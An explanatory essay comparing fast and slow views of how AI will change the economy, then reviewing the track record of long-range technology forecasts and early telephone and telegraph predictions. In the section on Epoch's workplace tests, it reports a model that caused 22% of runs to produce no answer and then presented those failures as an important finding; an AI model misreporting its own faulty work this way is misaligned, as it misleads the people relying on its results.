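MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this objection and have several answers. Technology as a whole is not one chain of steps, so even if drug development and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance far enough to raise the average. AIs doing research could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing the results, so the world would learn much more from the same laboratories. In some fields they could replace experiments with simulations.

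MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of AI replacing experiments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures. They estimate that in one year it did what would have taken 80 years by experiment. They note that it mostly predicts a protein's final shape, while experiments reveal other properties that matter for making drugs. AlphaFold made one step of drug development much faster, but the later steps still take years.

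Averaging across fields works well for technological progress as they count it, but less well for the claim that the world would become unrecognisable. A century of progress in mathematics and theoretical economics might leave hospitals, houses and roads much as they were. How far one field can make up for another also depends on what people want. If software became almost free while building and nursing stayed slow, people would spend most of their money on building and nursing, which would limit how fast the economy could grow.

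MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions would fall behind. They compare the accelerated decade to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a recent example of a fixed timetable, they point out that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. They think rapid change is dangerous because institutions are slow, whereas their critics expect slow institutions to keep the change from being rapid.

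### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI, and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

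Forecasts often fail to separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. In medicine, an AI that can read X-rays is an invention. A version that connects to a hospital's records and satisfies the regulator is an innovation. One hospital may adopt it within a year, but diffusion takes longer because most hospitals have to buy it, train their staff and reorganise their work around it.

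Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention, even by AI that improves itself, shortens only the first stage. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which expects fast change, includes much of their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One of the more complex tools was a sepsis detector that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

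Self-driving cars are their example of a limit on learning. The more a car can drive, the more data it collects and the better it becomes, but developers could expand road testing only a little at a time without endangering people, so the process took more than two decades. A game-playing AI can go through the same cycle in hours because its failures are harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, so they reject part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's premise. Their argument about diffusion does not depend on rejecting it, because even a superintelligent drug designer would need patients for its trials. They present slow change as the median outcome but give no probabilities, so their forecast is hard to score.

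### What happened with electric motors

The economist Paul David gave the standard historical argument that new technologies spread slowly in a 1990 paper about electricity and computers. Companies began selling electricity from central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not grow much faster until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

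The delay came largely from how factories used steam. One large engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts had to be short, so owners built upwards and packed the machines close together. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was working.

Many of the first factory owners to try electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one part of the factory without stopping the rest.

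That meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to pull it down. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. By about 1920, electric motors provided roughly half of factory power, and the gains began to appear in the national figures.

An office that uses AI to draft the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. If AI follows the same course as electricity, the large gains will come from organisations designed around it, most of which do not exist yet. In that case, forecasters could infer little about the eventual size of the change from small effects in the early years.

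The comparison is limited because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a new motor, could help to redesign the organisation that uses it. Much of what AI changes is software, which a company can replace without pulling down a building. New firms can also start with AI and take customers from slower ones. But mines, power lines, hospitals and houses are more like David's factories. Davidson's seven-year electrification would require owners to scrap and rebuild such things about ten times faster than they did then, and cheap expert advice removes only some of their reasons for waiting.

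### The case against slow diffusion

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training to adopt a sepsis detector, but a doctor needs only a phone to ask a chatbot for a second opinion. People in cautious professions have already started using AI without waiting for their institutions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

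These figures show that AI is easy to start using, unlike electric motors. They are weaker evidence of how much work it changes. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still has the same beds, staff and waiting list.

The group also argues that most of the economy could lag without slowing the changes that matter most. In its scenario, the important users are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models to do research. The group expects these companies, once they have superintelligence, to use it to tackle the other bottlenecks, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. It accepts that factories and robots present a bigger barrier, but thinks this will be overcome too.

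This narrows the disagreement, because a small number of powerful users could change a war or a government while most people's working lives stayed much the same. Whether that makes the world unrecognisable depends on which of the earlier meanings a forecaster is using. The argument also relies on superintelligence to remove the obstacles, so anyone who doubts that AI will become that capable has no reason to accept this part.

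The group also disputes the claimed limit on how fast AI can learn. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The group argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI needed far more data than people do, and that future AI may need less.

This answer is more convincing about learning than about proving safety. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a company would need an enormous amount of driving to show directly that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, however quickly the cars learned. Testing a drug for rare side effects poses the same problem. Regulators could accept other evidence, such as simulations, but they would have to decide to do so.

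Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast the world changes. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat today's organisations and professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

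Kapoor and colleagues also use drug trials as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think we should also ask whether people can make testing faster, perhaps with computer simulations and different rules. On this view, the speed of change is partly a political choice. Someone forecasting AI's effect on medicine would need to forecast what drug regulators will allow as well as what AI can do.

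### What AI has changed so far

People have adopted generative AI quickly but, at least at first, used it little. One study that both sides discuss found that 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by about 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, compared with the extra 27 percentage points a year that explosive growth would require.

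These figures are more than two years old, and AI can do much more now. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, because a single question to a chatbot can shape an important decision. It prefers to measure what customers will pay. MacAskill and Moorhouse put revenue growth at the major AI companies at two- to threefold a year in early 2025. Revenue shows that customers value the product, but it also rises when companies buy AI to experiment and haven't yet gained anything from it.

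Hong, Burnham and Bye observed in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the economic impact of AI still seemed to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest this is because work that is mostly right can still be unusable. To test this, Epoch AI gave AI models the kind of work its staff do and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees.

According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

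Hong and colleagues stress that 65% does not mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements first, and their mistakes would worry a manager. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, crammed so much into a chart that it became hard to understand. Staff had to find and fix every such mistake.

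Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. So a top benchmark score did not mean a model could take over the work.

The test covers a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, whose staff chose the tasks and marked the answers. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the test leaves out a success. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

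Other evaluators have seen similar gaps. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He pointed out that this standard excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgement.

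The results fit slow change so far, but they also suggest how it could speed up. As long as a person must check everything, an AI that drafts ten hours' work in a minute may save only a few of those hours. Once its work is reliable enough to use unchecked, it saves nearly all of them. AI could reach that point on many tasks within a short period if they need similar kinds of reliability, and the economic figures would show little sign of this beforehand.

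### Evidence that would separate the two views

Much of the news about AI fits both views. Each side expects better benchmark scores, more users and AI companies that rely heavily on their own models. The useful evidence comes from places where capability is already high and something else might hold change back:

| What to watch | Would support fast change | Would support slow change |
|---|---|---|
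| Economic growth in rich countries | It rises far above 3% a year and stays there | It rises slightly, over decades |
| New drugs | The time from discovery to approval falls by years | AI finds many more candidates, which wait for trials |
| High-stakes work | Organisations let AI act without checking each result | More and more jobs consist of supervising AI |
| Physical industry | Companies build factories and laboratories around AI within a few years | They add AI to existing plants and replace them at the usual rate |
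| Forecasting and persuasion | AI clearly outperforms trained people | AI stays close to their level |

The last row comes from a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. If AI clearly outperformed trained people, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what intelligence can achieve, but not against their view that hospitals adopt software slowly.

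Growth figures would be the most decisive evidence and probably the last to arrive. Over a decade, the world economy would grow by about a third at 3% a year and almost fourteenfold at 30%. That difference would be unmistakable, but a forecaster who waited to see it would learn the answer no earlier than anyone else.

An earlier sign is how long people take to start relying on AI for a task once it can do it to the required standard. The delay was short for Epoch's basic charts, but Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI and needs nobody's permission to use it. If hospitals, builders and courts hand over work about as quickly once AI meets their standards, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about adoption. If they take ten years, even a superintelligence would change those parts of life slowly.

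## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Everyone arguing about how fast AI will change the world is making a long-range technology forecast. People have made such forecasts for well over a century. Researchers have checked several large collections of them, and in most collections between a third and a half of the forecasts came true. These rates are hard to use as a guide because they depend on what people chose to predict, how precisely they worded it and who judged the results.

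### Inventions and their effects

George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it.

Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. A sceptic who expects life in 2050 to be much like life today is also making a forecast, and cannot claim a better record just because that forecast sounds cautious.

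Wise found that people were significantly worse at predicting what a technology would do than at predicting the technology itself. The claim that AI will make the world unrecognisable is a prediction about a technology's effects.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. Kahn was a well-known nuclear strategist who then co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that studied the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century.

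Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that each expert gave every forecast a mark from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the authors had been thinking. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, because a forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

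About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data didn't explain why. Albright thought the computing and communication forecasts did better because the equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment with it, and their inventions helped keep the trend going.

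If Albright is right, the best forecasts extended a trend that an attentive person could already see. AI forecasters can also extend long trends in computing power and its cost. But while Kahn and Wiener could infer from such a trend that businesses would use computers everywhere, that is much less than knowing how people would live as a result.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Getting 45 out of 100 right may be a good result for forecasts this specific. Someone who had given each a 45% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far more confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible person who would argue that it was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

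That sentence could mean that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought 90–95% of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book then lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If these possibilities were less likely than the first hundred, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a better than 83% chance.

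Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation on the main list 90%. Each of the 45 that came true adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the 55 that did not adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is then:

(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.45

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Even if Kahn and Wiener meant only 65%, the lowest figure Muehlhauser considers for "a great likelihood", they would have scored 0.29.

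Less confident forecasts would have been less embarrassing, but they would not have scored well. A forecaster who knew in advance that 45% of the innovations would happen, and gave each one that probability, would have scored 0.2475, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To do much better, a forecaster has to tell the likely innovations from the unlikely ones. If a fifth of the list was about computers and communication, giving those forecasts 80% and all the others 36% would have scored about 0.22.

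Overconfidence is common, but rarely this severe. Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered fairly hard general-knowledge questions. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70–80% of the time.

Kahn and Wiener might have objected to this kind of scoring. They called their book a framework for speculation, denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and warned that uncertainty is usually very great beyond five or ten years. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) offers a similar defence of forecasting in general, which is that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than without it. But Kahn and Wiener also called the hundred innovations probable, and a reader who planned around a 90% chance of each would have planned badly.

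### Forecasts with dates

The hundred innovations reflect the judgement of two men. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) uses a wider sample, drawn from 16 reports by organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team established the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess.

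The team counted a forecast as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener got 12 of 32 (38%) right, fairly close to the result of Albright's panel.

Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and population forecasts 41%. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. This is a reason to be cautious about predictions of explosive economic growth, although Mullins notes that about half of the economic forecasts came from imagined scenarios, one of the less successful methods.

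Forecasters who extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those who relied on expert opinion only 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and can revise their answers after each round, once they have read an anonymous summary of everyone's responses. The low score may be due to the study's questions as much as to its experts. Some of its forecasts were so loosely worded that they seemed to describe things that already existed. One predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

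Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing. A random guess at the date would have succeeded 21% of the time, assuming each event could fall anywhere within a 59-year period. The conclusion is sound for trends and mathematical models, which did much better than 21%. But expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in this comparison, and the test could show only that the experts were not clearly worse than guessing. The analyst who commissioned the work also found the comparison unconvincing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) writes that he has rarely seen a long-range forecasting exercise that allows a fair comparison with chance.

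Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, but the team could calculate this only for the 236 events that had happened. Someone who predicted in 1967 that people would hibernate by 2000 was surely too optimistic, but the calculation leaves out such forecasts because the event has no actual date to compare with the predicted one. Including them would shift the balance towards optimism.

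### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, wanted to answer critics who say that people cannot predict the distant future. He had a stake in the result, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he asked a research group, Arb Research, to check predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers famous for entertaining readers because choosing people famous for a correct prediction would have biased the result.

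Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. The table shows how many were right, excluding those for less than 30 years ahead and those with unclear results. "Hard" predictions are those that Arb thought went well beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture | Hard predictions |
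|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three men did better on technology (a combined score of 51%) than on how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). This fits what Wise had found in a different set of predictions.

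One accurate forecast was Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Other forecasts were wrong. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and Heinlein predicted the end of cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

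Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, thought Clarke's were fairly solid and Heinlein's poor, and judged the overall record "fine". He thinks past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, two questions that critics often treat as one. *The Year 2000* fits this description well, since its predictions were much better than the confidence levels attached to them.

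His "fine" is subjective, as he admits, because nobody has a standard for how many such predictions a thoughtful person should get right. The percentages also leave out the unclear cases. If those count as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

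A software engineer who checked the predictions of professional futurists, sampled from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, reached a much harsher verdict. Among those who had made enough clear predictions to score, the best got 10% right. He blamed their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. People with deep knowledge of one industry, such as Microsoft's early leaders, seemed to do better. But he had picked those people from memory, and successful forecasters are easier to remember.

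### Why graders disagree

Assessments of the predictions made by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the Singularity, differ widely. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and other future years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil assessed 108 of his own predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94%.

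For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded. They rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A larger group of volunteers later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They rated 52% false, and the false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. A supporter had claimed 86% accuracy for one list of Kurzweil's predictions, but a software engineer who assessed the same list put the figure at 7%.

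Part of the gap comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. A paragraph about computers in clothing might contain one prediction or six, and splitting the successful paragraphs more finely than the others raises the score. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once. An author tends to choose the reading that makes his sentence true. Outsiders who misunderstand a prediction can err in the other direction, because they are then grading a more or less random statement about the future, and *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that most such statements turn out false.

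Similar disputes arose over Arb's grades. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and the first person reached orbit in 1961. Arb marked the prediction wrong because Heinlein had been describing ordinary people who retire to the Moon, and it kept that grade after a reader objected. Arb had also marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that a single electronic brain would control all aircraft, but it changed that grade after the same reader complained.

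Grading by machine does not remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model and Arb agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so some of this agreement came from the adjustment.

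Precise wording would prevent many of these arguments about whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so we need only decide whether an error of about 3% or 4% is acceptable. He contrasts this with a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That phrase could cover the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, or no machine built that century. A forecast that relies on the word "unrecognisable" is hard to judge for the same reason.

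The choice of what to predict can change an accuracy score even more than the grading does. Karnofsky mentions two other studies that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but says he cannot interpret them without knowing how difficult the predictions were. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, but "partly" is a generous standard, and people remember Wells for his foresight.

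Other people's forecasts from the same period would help show how difficult the predictions were. If a group of engineers in 1967 had assigned probabilities to Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, researchers could now check whether the two men forecast better than the engineers did. Muehlhauser knows of no such poll. Arb did rate the difficulty of each prediction, but its raters already knew how the twentieth century had turned out, which makes it hard to judge how strange something like a pocket telephone once seemed.

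### Looking several decades ahead

In Mullins's sample, the success rate barely changed with how far ahead forecasts looked. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 36% for longer ones. But the allowed error grew with distance, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. Long-range forecasts could therefore have had much larger errors despite scoring about the same. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did clearly worse than those for 2009, although the 2019 predictions were different ones and may have been bolder.

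Better-designed evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise multiple-choice questions about politics and economics so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. In his 2005 results, accuracy declined towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected from others' descriptions. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

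A count of hits and misses also leaves out events that nobody predicted. A book could get all hundred of its forecasts right and never mention the most important event of the period. Kahn and Wiener were willing to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the previous two. If it had brought many more, the scores above would not reflect that mistake. Low hit rates are therefore a reason to doubt any particular prediction about the future, including that little will change, and they are poor evidence that the future will resemble the present.

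Forecasters can't simply use the 45% from *The Year 2000* as the chance of superintelligence, because Kahn and Wiener listed separate innovations, such as lasers and satellite broadcasts, each of which could arrive without the others. The full AI scenario needs three large developments in a row, and a 45% chance at each step would give about a 9% chance of all three.

Karnofsky argues that the possibility deserves serious attention even if today's AI forecasts turn out to be no better than Heinlein's. He expects them to be better, because the people making them have spent thousands of hours on the arguments, whereas the three writers were mostly guessing. Wise's finding about expertise is a reason to doubt how much that work will help.

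## What went wrong with predictions about the telegraph, the telephone and the internet?

Wise found that expertise in a field did not make predictions about it more accurate. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a partial exception in the early history of the telephone. The people who built and sold telephones made some remarkably good predictions about them, while some of the worst came from journalists and reformers. Pool tries to explain why in his book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

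### Pool's study of the telephone

Pool collected 186 predictions from a period of 65 years, starting with the telephone's invention in 1876. He asked who had foreseen the telephone's effects and by what methods, and compared the predictions with what had happened. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe the four types into which he sorted them:

- People will use the telephone in a certain way, for example to listen to concerts.
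- People will use it in a certain way and society will change as a result, for example because managers who can telephone their factories move their offices elsewhere.
- Wide use of the telephone will change society, for example by ending wars.
- Anything else.

Pool concluded that the best forecasters had considered both what engineers could make a device do and what its market would be. Few of the predictions he collected contained much analysis of the market, meaning who would pay for the device, how much they would pay, and what they already used instead.

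A letter from Alexander Graham Bell to British investors in March 1878 shows how the two fit together. At the time, a telephone was usually one end of a private wire between two buildings. Bell pointed out that gas and water pipes already ran under the streets of large cities, with branches into each building. He thought telephone wires could do the same, connecting homes, shops and factories to a central office where somebody would join any two of them on request. Later, more wires would link the central offices of different cities. Bell admitted that this wasn't feasible in 1878. He suggested starting by selling telephones as a cheap replacement for the speaking tubes and bells that people already paid for in large houses.

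The central office cut the cost of wiring. If every pair of subscribers needs its own wire, 1,000 subscribers need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 wires, but with a central office they need only 1,000. Without one, the wiring would have made a telephone in every house unaffordable. Bell considered both the wiring and who would pay for the service, whereas an engineer might have overlooked the customers and a salesman the wiring.

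Bell and his colleagues could also help make their predictions come true, so an outsider who used the same method would probably do worse. Theodore Vail, for example, who became AT&T's most important executive, spent much of his career building the universal network he had forecast.

Pool also already knew which predictions had succeeded when he looked for what the good ones had in common, and one technology is a small sample. He found it hard to say exactly what set the better forecasters apart. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes him calling "aft-casts", or explanations of the past, "almost as hard as forecasts". Book and Frontani mention a later study in which high-school students were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting which technologies would succeed.

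### What people thought the telephone was for

Many early enthusiasts expected people to use the telephone mainly for listening. Bell's public demonstrations encouraged this idea because the audience often heard music or a recitation. The American novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home in slippers and a dressing gown, choosing from the day's entertainments in every city on Earth.

The entrepreneur Tivadar Puskás tried something similar in Budapest. His telephone newspaper, which opened in 1893, offered news, share prices and reports from parliament during the day, and concerts, plays and lectures in the evening. According to American Heritage, it eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Bellamy and Puskás were right that people wanted entertainment at home, but they expected the telephone to supply it, and radio later did so without a wire to every home.

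Some people made the opposite mistake with television and first thought of it as a way for two people to talk to each other. Elton (1991) describes this example in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, along with a similar confusion over videotex, a service that displayed pages of text on a screen at home. Its promoters expected customers to read what publishers provided, but messages between customers turned out to be very important.

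In 1982, Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues made a forecast about videotex that got the uses and the number of customers nearly right but the technology wrong. They foresaw that Americans would send messages, shop and look up information online by 1998, as the Pew Research Center later noted. They also estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex failed in the United States, but about 42% of households had internet access in 2000.

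People who write about failed predictions often quote a fake memo, dated 1876, in which a committee at Western Union, the American telegraph company, calls Bell's plans "idiotic". Wondermark's *True Stuff* explains that the memo first appeared in print in 1968, when an engineer combined two versions that had been circulating among his colleagues. Western Union probably did turn down Bell's patent, but the only source for the famous $100,000 price is a 1915 recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson.

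Western Union's president, William Orton, had good reasons to prefer the telegraph. Most of his business came from short commercial messages. His engineers could send up to four at once along a single wire, while Bell's telephone carried one conversation over a short distance. The railway lawyer Chauncey Depew recalled decades later that Orton had called the telephone a toy and talked him out of investing $10,000 in it. But Depew also recalled Orton saying that Western Union owned a rival patent and would take the business from Bell if the telephone proved valuable.

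Western Union then bought more patents, hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone and put it into production. Bell's company sued, and Western Union left the telephone business in 1879. Orton's company took telephones seriously enough to compete, though he may not have imagined how they would change ordinary life.

William Preece, a British engineer and the Post Office's electrician, did make the remark about the telephone for which people mock him. On 2 May 1879 a parliamentary committee asked him whether the public would widely adopt it, and he answered "I think not", according to Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009). He thought Americans needed telephones more, because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind".

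This was a fairly good market analysis for a while. *Troublesome telephony* (Kay, 2015) reports that a telephone subscription in London cost £20 a year. The youngest Post Office messengers earned seven shillings a week, or about £18 a year, and could also carry parcels. Early telephones were also hard to use. In 1881 a solicitor in Leeds gave notice that he was giving his up, because it would have been quicker to walk to the offices of nine out of ten of the people he wanted to speak to.

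Ten years after Preece's testimony, the largest British telephone company still had fewer than 24,000 subscribers' lines, partly because of his own employer, the Post Office. After a court ruled in 1880 that its telegraph monopoly covered telephones, the Post Office took a tenth of the telephone companies' receipts and, until 1884, confined each exchange to a few miles around its town. In the United States, Bell's system had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910, according to Elon University. Preece forecast the 1880s reasonably well but was wrong about the twentieth century, when telephones became cheaper and better relative to errand boys.

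### The telegraph and world peace

Predictions about the telegraph's effect on society were much bolder than these. In August 1858 engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The Times of London wrote that nothing since Columbus had so enlarged "the sphere of human activity", a line Field quotes on the title page of *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria he hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between their countries. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick went further in a book about the telegraph published that year, arguing that old prejudices and hostilities could not survive once every nation could exchange thoughts with every other.

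They had some evidence that slow news could cause bloodshed. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that most angered Americans. In January 1815 British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. A transatlantic telegraph cable might have prevented the battle and perhaps the war.

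The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not operate until 1866. As the telegraph spread, governments also used it to start wars. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador to make it sound like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war six days later. In 1914 European leaders exchanged telegrams throughout the crisis that led to the First World War, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram.

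Buchanan's narrower hope has come true so far, since Britain and the United States have not fought each other again. But they had already been at peace for 43 years when the cable opened, so the cable was probably not the main reason.

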